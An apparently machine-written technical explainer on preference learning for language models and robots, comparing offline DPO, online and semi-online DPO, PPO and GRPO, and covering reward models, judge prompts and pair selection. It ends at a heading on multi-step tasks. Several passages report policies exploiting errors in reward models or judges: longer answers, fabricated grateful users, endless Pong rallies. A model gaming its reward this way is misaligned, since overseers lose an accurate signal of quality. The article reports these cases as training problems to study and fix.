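# Online direct preference optimisation compared with reward-model-based and reward-free learning in language and robotics

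## Preference data, reward models and direct methods

Preference learning trains a model from comparisons. An annotator judges which of two behaviours for the same input is better, and training then makes behaviour like the preferred one more probable. The model may be a language model answering a question or a controller moving a robot's joints. Both are policies, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability. Developers use preference learning mostly where they can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip, but cannot write down a formula for it.

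There are two main families of method. The older one first trains a second network, the reward model, to give behaviours scores that agree with the comparisons, and then trains the policy to earn high scores. For language models, this procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy's probabilities straight from the labelled pairs. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a fixed set of pairs in its original form, while online variants have the policy generate new pairs as it trains.

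### Why comparisons, and how they turn into scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robot tasks. Their annotators were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They watched two clips of one to two seconds and chose one, called it a tie, or said the clips could not be compared. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

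Human inconsistency only partly explains why comparisons can work better than scores. Christiano and colleagues also tested both kinds of label without human error by having a program generate them from the true reward. On the simulated robot tasks, learning to predict comparisons still worked much better than learning to predict scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore strong when people do the labelling, but weaker as a general claim about what networks learn best from.

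A comparison records which behaviour won but not by how much, so a narrow win and a decisive one look the same in the data. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addressed this by letting people mark the strength of their preference on a scale. Most later work keeps the plain comparison label and estimates the strength of preference from how often annotators disagree.

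That recovery needs an assumption connecting scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose behaviours A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% preference. A score gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Read in the other direction, if 73 out of 100 annotators pick A, the model puts A one point above B. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

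The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −2 and −3, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The assumption also puts all behaviours on a single scale, so it cannot represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It implies that annotators stop making mistakes once the gap is large enough, but people sometimes press the wrong button even then. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random.

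### The reward-model route

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline for language models in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples of the task. Later training starts from this supervised model, and a frozen copy of it normally becomes the reference policy, the model from which later training should not drift too far.

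In the second phase the supervised model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt $x$, and annotators mark a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The reward model is often a copy of the same language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

which is the same as making the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. If the reward model places the winner one point above the loser, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it places the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31. Gradient descent on many thousands of pairs pushes the scores towards an ordering that fits the annotators.

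The third phase trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ against this learned score:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

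An answer is a string of discrete tokens, so one cannot directly differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, which samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score better than expected, where the definition of the expected score depends on the algorithm.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, gets its expectation from a learned value function, usually another large network. An action's advantage is, roughly, how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted. PPO multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its probability before the update, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO gains nothing from raising a good token's probability by more than 20%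 in one update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a computationally light approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. The KL penalty instead restrains the policy's total distance from the reference policy over the whole of training.

PPO-style RLHF takes a lot of memory because it loads four models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function, or "critic" (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

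Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and applies to every token in the answer. If two answers score 1 and two score 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The rest is much like PPO, including the clipping, although the standard version adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because an answer's advantage is entirely relative to the other answers in its group.

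PPO and GRPO can both optimise a score from any source. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) notes that some tasks supply a true reward, so no reward model has to be learned. For example, a GRPO run that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems uses neither preference pairs nor a learned reward model, so its success is not direct evidence about either.

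### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and asks for its exact solution. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the algebra line by line, and it is short enough to follow here. Fix a prompt $x$ and suppose for the moment that the reward $r(x,y)$ is known. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the whole objective becomes one average:

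$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+r(x,y)\Big].$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the logarithm and join the reference policy in the denominator, which then reads $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. That product is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing by its own total fixes this. Call the total

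$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The problem is now

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]-\log Z(x).$$

The first term is a KL divergence between the policy and the distribution in the denominator. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The second term does not depend on the policy at all. So the best policy is the distribution in the denominator:

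$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy weights each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A smaller β penalises departures from the reference policy less, so the same difference in reward shifts the probabilities further. For example, if there are only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each 50%, and their rewards differ by 1, then the optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer 73% with β = 1 and 88% with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of that answer are about 22,000 to 1.

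Researchers knew this formula well before DPO, and on its own it is not much use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. The step that Rafailov and colleagues added was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every reward function thus corresponds to a log-ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference policy, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model. The two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, and the intractable term cancels:

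$$P(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

What remains is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_i=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\big)\ \text{ for } i=w,l.$$

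Computing the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss for a preference pair requires the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference policy, four in total. Offline DPO doesn't require training a reward network or value function, or generating text during training.

The quantity $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ is called the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the predicted preference rises only to about 53% with β = 0.1. Reaching 73% requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to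 grow by a factor of about 22,000. Because these are probabilities of whole answers, that growth can come from small changes per token. For answers of 100 tokens, each token of the winner need only become about 5% more probable and each token of the loser about 5% less.

Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The weight is close to 1 when the loser's implicit reward is much higher than the winner's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

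DPO does learn a reward model, which it stores in the policy's own probabilities, so it is a little misleading to say that DPO does away with rewards. Lambert calls that claim a common misunderstanding. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as a log-ratio. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so they predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) calls DPO "reward-free" but also says that it implicitly optimises a reward. The paper presents its own method as avoiding both explicit and implicit rewards.

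The derivation showing that DPO and RLHF solve the same problem applies to the ideal optimum, but the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in each pair in the dataset. Training can lower the loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and this shifts probability to other answers. Lambert notes that both answers do become less probable in practice. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two 50% each and never produces the third, and the dataset holds a single pair in which the first beats the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% minimises the DPO loss. The penalised RLHF objective would rule this policy out, because it imposes an infinite penalty on producing any answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability.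 The example is extreme, but it shows how much the choice of compared answers can matter when a method learns only from those comparisons.

### Two questions that often get mixed up

Xu and colleagues sort methods into "reward-based" (typically PPO) and "reward-free" (typically DPO). But PPO and DPO, as people usually run them, differ in two ways. PPO uses an explicit reward model and learns from answers the policy has just written, while standard DPO uses no explicit reward model and learns from answers collected before training. If PPO beats DPO, that result alone is not enough to tell whether the reward model or the fresh answers made the difference.

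It helps to ask separately whether a method uses an explicit reward model and whether the behaviours it compares come from the current policy.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call learning on-policy when the current policy generates the answers, and online when the feedback is also given immediately. By this definition, even a dataset written by the starting model is off-policy after the first update, because the policy has changed. Many datasets are much further off-policy. Lambert reports that developers of the language models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took every preferred answer from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and every rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The earlier Tülu 3 data included some answers from the model being trained.

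Who does the labelling is a different matter again. People, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model can each label old pairs or new ones. The four arrangements that come up most often look like this:

| Method | Explicit reward model? | Source of the labels or scores | Behaviours from the current policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | People or a language model, before training | No |
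| Online DPO with a language-model judge | No | The judge, during training | Yes, at every update |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Yes | The reward model, once per round | Partly: new at the start of each round, older by its end |
| PPO | Yes | The reward model, during training | Yes |

Offline DPO and PPO differ in both of the yes-or-no columns. Online DPO with a judge shares its loss with offline DPO and its fresh samples with PPO, which makes it the useful case for telling the two explanations apart. (In each step the policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the DPO loss does the rest.)

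Online DPO uses the DPO loss, but it is not reward-free when a reward model labels its data. That reward model must first be trained on preference pairs, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, just as it can under PPO. Guo and colleagues add that this setup only partly solves the problem of stale data. The answers are new, but the reward model was usually trained on a fixed set of older answers from other models, so it must score text unlike anything in its training data.

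When there is a reward model, freshness therefore matters both in the answers that train the policy and in the comparisons that train the reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept both fresh by sending new clips to annotators throughout training. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Language models are now often trained in a way closer to this second arrangement, with the reward model frozen while the policy changes.

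A language-model judge also deserves some suspicion, because its verdicts depend on its own training, which quite possibly included other people's preference data. Calling online DPO with such a judge "reward-free" is correct if a reward model means a network trained on the task's preference pairs to output scores, but the method still uses a learned evaluator.

### The other meaning of "reward-free"

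In reinforcement learning theory, "reward-free" also names an unrelated problem. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies an agent that first explores its environment without any reward. The agent then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it has already gathered. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the same two phases, exploration and then planning, and measures an algorithm by how many episodes of exploration it needs. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term more loosely, for any exploration that ignores the external reward when choosing actions, whether blind or driven by a form of curiosity. Other authors extend the term to learning useful representations of an environment before any task is set.

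In that literature, the reward is supplied late or is not used in exploration, but it is usually an explicit function. Reward-free preference learning has feedback from the start, as labelled pairs, but no separate network to convert it into scores. From here on, "reward-free" has only this second meaning.

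## How online direct preference optimisation works

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss, but the policy generates the response pairs during training and an annotator labels them immediately. Guo and colleagues built a simple version with a language model as the annotator. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L.

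### The training loop

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to it, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. Ask the annotator which response is better.
4. Compute the DPO loss on the labelled pair and update the policy.

The next step starts from the updated policy, so the current model generates every pair. Each step handles a batch of prompts, and Guo and colleagues used 128. They took the prompts from existing preference datasets and discarded the original responses, so the prompts are fixed, as in offline DPO, and only the responses are new. The reference policy is the supervised model, frozen throughout.

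In step 4, the policy's parameters affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities in the DPO formula, and they determine which responses the policy generates and therefore which pair the annotator labels. A full derivative of the average loss would include a term for the second effect. Guo and colleagues omit this term by putting a "stop-gradient" on the sampling and labelling steps, so the update treats the two responses and the label as constants, as if they had come from a dataset.

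The main reason is practical. Ordinary differentiation does not work through sampled text or a choice between two options, and estimating the missing term would bring back the noisy sampling-based gradients that DPO was meant to avoid. The term would also favour pairs with a low loss, even when the loss is low simply because one response is obviously bad.

Without the term, online DPO does not descend one fixed objective, because the set of pairs changes as the policy does. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of a better policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theoretical guarantee links a drop in DPO's loss to a rise in expected reward. They chose which version of the model to keep by its reward on held-out prompts.

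To label pairs of summaries, Guo and colleagues gave the judge definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, along with the original post and both candidates, and told it to answer "1" or "2". They then read off the probabilities of those two tokens. Language models tend to favour the response in one position regardless of its content, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives response A 70% when A comes first, but gives B 60% when B comes first. A's average is (70 + 40)/2 = 55%, so A narrowly wins. With only the second order, B would have won. Two samples from the same policy are often close in quality, so a modest position bias could decide many labels.

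### One update in numbers

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on any pair is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. The weight on the gradient is 0.5 whichever response was preferred.

Now suppose that, later in training, a pair turns up whose winner has a log-ratio of +2 and whose loser has one of −3. The policy has become about 7 times as likely as the reference policy to write the winner, and about 20 times less likely to write the loser. The margin between the implicit rewards, the loss and the gradient weight are

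$$0.1\times 2-0.1\times(-3)=0.5,\qquad -\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474,\qquad \sigma(-0.5)=0.378.$$

DPO already ranks this pair correctly but still gives it three quarters of the weight it would have had at the start. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. The correctly ranked pair therefore gets about 60% as much weight as the incorrectly ranked one. The weight falls slowly as the margin grows, reaching 0.1 only when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 22. With a small β, DPO therefore keeps pushing pairs apart long after it ranks them correctly.

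"Correctly" here means only that the policy favours the winner over the loser more than the reference policy did, because implicit rewards measure change from the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote the loser 1,000 times as often as the winner, the policy in this example still writes the loser about 7 times as often, so the continued push is useful.

Fresh pairs usually differ from this example. The average log-ratio of the policy's own responses is its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is never negative. When the policy samples at its own probabilities, a response that training has made 20 times rarer has at most a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in each draw. A more typical fresh pair might have log-ratios of +6 and +4, which gives a margin of 0.2 and a weight of 0.45 if the first response wins. The example's log-ratio of −3 is more likely in offline DPO, which can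 keep training on an old losing response after the policy has stopped generating it.

### How often to refresh the generating model

Large training runs often use separate processors for writing responses and for updating the policy. The processors that write responses use a copy of the policy, which can be replaced with the latest version more or less often. Lanchantin and colleagues set this frequency with one number, s, the number of policy updates between replacements. Training is fully online when s = 1. When s = ∞, it is offline, and in their experiments the starting model writes all the responses.

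A larger s reduces waiting. While the generating copy stays fixed, it can produce responses for every prompt in the coming interval in parallel, and the annotator can label them without delaying the updates. With s = 100 and the batch size of 64 they used for mathematics, each interval covers 6,400 prompts. Semi-online DPO performed similarly to fully online DPO in their tests, so they question whether the freshest samples are worth the extra engineering.

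The value of s doesn't carry over from one task to another, though. On chat prompts, they found an interval of 100 too unstable to use. They trained on only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so training would go through the whole set about three times between refreshes. The important quantity is presumably how far the policy has moved since the last refresh, which also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and β.

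Later applications use the semi-online arrangement mostly for convenience. *CoRe* (2026) trains a model that rewrites queries for a video search engine. The system that scores the rewrites also serves live users, so the developers build each round's pairs in a single batch and run the scoring during off-peak hours. In *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), the policy generates protein sequences, a set of property predictors labels them, and several updates follow before the next round. In both cases, the evaluator is computationally demanding and works best in large batches.

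Both DPO and GRPO can train on stale samples, and the degree of staleness can be varied in either algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO fully on-policy because they thought the theory for correcting stale samples was unclear. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) has since described a GRPO procedure that freezes a copy of the policy, generates a large batch of responses, shuts down the generator to free its memory, and then makes many updates on the stored data.

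### A fixed or a moving reference policy

The generating model produces the responses to be compared, and the reference policy supplies the baseline probabilities in the loss. A developer can refresh both together, or refresh only the generating model and keep the original reference policy.

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed for chat prompts but updated it along with the generator for mathematics, because with a fixed reference the mathematics responses risked collapsing to a very short length, and accuracy fell when they did. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones. When training became unstable, the policy seems to have exaggerated this pattern by producing extremely short answers.

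Xiao and colleagues describe two approaches to the reference policy. Some methods drop it to save memory and computation, while others keep it for stability, citing evidence that models can degenerate without it, and update it during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried two ways of updating it. The soft update blends a fraction α of the policy's parameters into the reference policy at every step. The hard update replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy every τ steps. For a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, α of 0.5 to 0.6 and τ of 512 worked well.

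Their explanation is based on the gradient weight, which falls as the margin on a pair grows, flattening the loss surface. If the probabilities of both responses have already started to drop, they suspect that the policy has trouble reversing the decline. Copying the policy into the reference resets every log-ratio to zero, which in the worked example would return the weight from 0.378 to 0.5. On a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the dataset, and the moving reference reduced this. On real tasks it also raised DPO's win rates, by 9.5 points with a Llama 3 model on general chat benchmarks. All these experiments used data fixed before training, so the gains came without online sampling.

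A moving reference also loosens the restraint on the policy, and the formula for the optimal policy shows by how much. Suppose that each round reaches its exact optimum for the same reward $r$, and that the result then becomes the next reference. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the policy that a single round would give with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 amount to one round at β = 0.01. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, but the direction is right: the penalty limits each round and not the total distance travelled. That is welcome if the labels are good and risky if the policy can exploit their errors.

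*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different objective, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Accuracy levelled off after early gains when the reference policy was fixed, but was still rising at 8,000 updates when the reference was refreshed every 160 updates. GRPO's accuracy changed little with the refresh schedule in the same comparison, so the benefit depends on the training objective.

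### Two responses or the best and worst of several

A comparison needs at least two responses, but two may be too similar for the model to learn much from them. A common alternative is to sample a larger group, score every response, and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as the standard online DPO algorithm and uses a reward model to score the responses. A method called "online DPO" is therefore not necessarily reward-free.

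Selecting responses by score takes less computation than comparing every pair. Eight responses need eight scores, but they form 28 pairs, so a judge that reads every pair in both orders would have to run 56 times. The update also takes less computation than GRPO's, because it computes gradients only for the selected responses instead of the whole group. *CoRe*, which pairs the top few responses with the bottom few, identifies this as its main computational advantage over GRPO.

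When a program can check answers, Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct response to a prompt with a random incorrect one. They skip the prompt if its responses are all correct or all incorrect, which happened for roughly half the mathematics prompts in some runs. Sampling more responses per prompt makes this less likely. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, two responses include one success and one failure only 18% of the time, but eight responses include at least one of each 57% of the time. Averaging the DPO loss over every correct–incorrect pair in the group made no substantial difference.

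When the scores come from a learned reward model, picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses can also select for the model's errors, since a response can score highest partly because the model overrates it. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses to chat prompts grow longer during training because their reward model gave longer responses higher scores. To compensate, they divided the reward by response length when choosing which version of the trained model to keep.

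Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, is another way to get contrast. The protein designers generate at a higher temperature in training than in evaluation so that the candidates vary more.

### Who labels the pairs

Most studies of online preference learning get their labels from a model instead of people. Guo and colleagues used a language-model judge, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for chat and an answer checker for mathematics. In *SVSR* (2026), which trains a model to check its own reasoning about images, a stronger teacher model chooses the preferred response. People may grade the finished models, but they rarely label pairs during training, although they did in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

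Online DPO would take a great deal of labour if people provided the feedback. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in the policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps. At 128 samples a step, that is about 256,000 samples, each needing its own judgement. At one minute per comparison, a person would need more than 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A company could in principle have 128 annotators work in parallel and finish in 33 hours, but the labels would be of limited use for the next run, which would generate different responses. Guo and colleagues discuss letting real users supply the feedback so that a model could adapt to one person, but they conclude that a single user could never produce enough.

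A language-model judge removes the bottleneck but makes its own errors. PaLM 2-L agreed with human preferences on 73% of summary comparisons and on 69% to 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On the summary task, human ratings of the trained model fell from 3.95 to 3.41 out of 5 when a smaller judge, the same size as the policy, replaced PaLM 2-L.

A developer can change the training goal by editing the judge's prompt, without collecting new preference data or retraining a reward model. Guo and colleagues tested this with response length. A policy trained under a judge prompted to assess only helpfulness wrote responses of about 120 tokens. When they changed the prompt to favour the shorter of two responses similar in quality, the average fell to about 90. A prompt asking for helpful and "very short" responses brought it down to about 40. Human ratings of quality also dropped,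 from 4.08 to 3.72 and then to 3.26, barely above the 3.19 of the supervised model from which training started.

They also used the prompt to fix a fault. In early runs, the policy had learned to continue the conversation by itself, adding an imaginary user who thanked it for being so helpful. Once someone noticed the problem, it was easy to fix by adding an instruction that told the judge to treat such responses as unhelpful.

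A reward model costs less per response and gives the scores needed to pair the best response with the worst, but if it is frozen, its own training data still goes stale as the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "no distribution shift" among the benefits of online DPO with a reward model, but this is true only of the responses that train the policy. When Guo and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the annotator for online DPO, the resulting policy lost clearly to the one trained with the live judge.

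The policy can also label its own responses, which removes the need for a second model. Judging a response is easier than writing one, so the policy may still learn from its own labels. Guo and colleagues object that this ties the judge to the policy's size and design, when a larger judge gives better results. The policy may also miss its own errors, since it is unlikely to mark down a false statement that it has learned as true.

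### Which pairs deserve a label

If expert judgements are scarce and text is cheap, it makes sense to generate many responses and label only a few pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out what the best selection would be for DPO. Let $J$ be the KL-penalised objective from which DPO derives, $\hat\pi_n$ the policy that DPO learns from $n$ labelled pairs, and $D$ the rule for choosing the pairs. Under their assumptions, and once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most a constant times

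$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the chosen comparisons provide about each direction in which the policy's parameters could change, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. The matrix $I$ measures how much an error in each direction would alter the policy's behaviour. The expression is large when the comparisons provide little information about a direction that strongly affects the policy's behaviour. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from those comparisons can improve on it by more than a constant factor, on average over the possible targets. Both matrices depend on the optimal policy, which is unknown, so in practice the paper substitutes the reference policy.

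In artificial tests by Han and colleagues, choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did badly, worse than choosing pairs uniformly. This is a reason for some caution about plain online DPO, which also samples responses by their probability, although from the current policy. Pairs sampled this way are relevant to what the model now does, but they can still be uninformative. On real language data, Han and colleagues used their criterion to select half of a set of 160,800 pairs. According to a GPT-4.1 judge, the resulting policy beat one trained on an arbitrary half. In all these tests, they selected pairs once, before training, rather than repeatedly in an online loop.

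Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, selected pairs during training, but used a reward model and a reinforcement learning update instead of the DPO loss. Their policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, generates 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small add-on networks that each predict which response in a pair would win, and the method sends the annotator the pair on which these predictions vary most. When the prompt was to classify the sentiment of a comment, the method chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.".

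This selects nearly the opposite of best-against-worst pairs. The result of comparing an excellent response with a terrible one is easy to predict, so the label adds little information, even though the pair gives the policy a clear direction. Asghari and colleagues label the uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy partly on high-against-low pairs that the reward model scores without new labels. DPO without a reward model has to use the same labelled pairs both to gain information and to train the policy.

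Uncertainty here means disagreement among the 100 networks, which triggers a label, rather than closeness in quality between two responses. If two responses are equally good, a label is essentially random and teaches little, which is why *SVSR* filters out ambiguous pairs. The networks may all agree that such a pair is near 50%, in which case their disagreement would be low. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) instead adds a bonus that steers the policy towards responses about which past data provides little information.

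### Getting more from few expert judgements

Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Several changes contributed to this tenfold reduction. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels, chooses uncertain pairs, and adds a small positive constant to the training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for human labellers and also scored the final policies, so the result shows how quickly the method learns that model's preferences. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, which extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels available.

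They also tried direct methods, which use no reward model. The best of these improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of their main method. The paper gives few details of these attempts, so it is hard to know how strong a version of online DPO they included. One plausible reason for the gap is that online DPO needs a label for every pair used in an update, whereas a reward model trained on a few thousand labels can score any number of new responses. This gives reward models an advantage when labels are scarce, regardless of whether the responses are fresh.

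A preference label carries at most one bit of information, so another option is to ask the expert for more detailed feedback. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) collect written critiques along with scores. They train the policy against a weaker "proxy" reward model for a while, collect new critiques of the policy's latest outputs, update the proxy with them, and repeat. They tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a stronger Claude model as the expert and trained the policy with GRPO, so this study also used neither human feedback nor DPO.

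They compared the results with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. For research plans, fine-tuning the proxy on the critiques recovered the full improvement with a tenth of the expert judgements. For stories, it recovered all of the improvement with a third of the judgements, and about 80% with as little as a twentieth. Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt instead took only a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the judgements, but recovered at most about 35% of the improvement. On research plans, it did no better than the proxy with its original prompt. The written reasons seem to have mattered, because when the proxy learned only the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors within 200 steps of each update.

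Ye and Benton also tested whether choosing which samples the expert reviews improves the proxy. They tried the samples on which the proxy's own grades varied most, and those on which proxy and expert disagreed most. Neither choice improved the proxy more than random selection did. Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, report gains for uncertain pairs, but Ye and Benton tested selection only on proxies that they adjusted through the prompt, which had room for just five to ten reviewed examples. With so few examples, how the prompt turned out mattered more than which samples it included.

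## Extending direct preference methods to tasks with many steps

The derivation of DPO treats a model's whole response to a prompt as a single action that ends the episode. A robot arm opening a drawer, or a language model navigating a shopping website, takes a long series of small actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Annotators compare whole stretches of such behaviour, but training has to adjust the individual actions.

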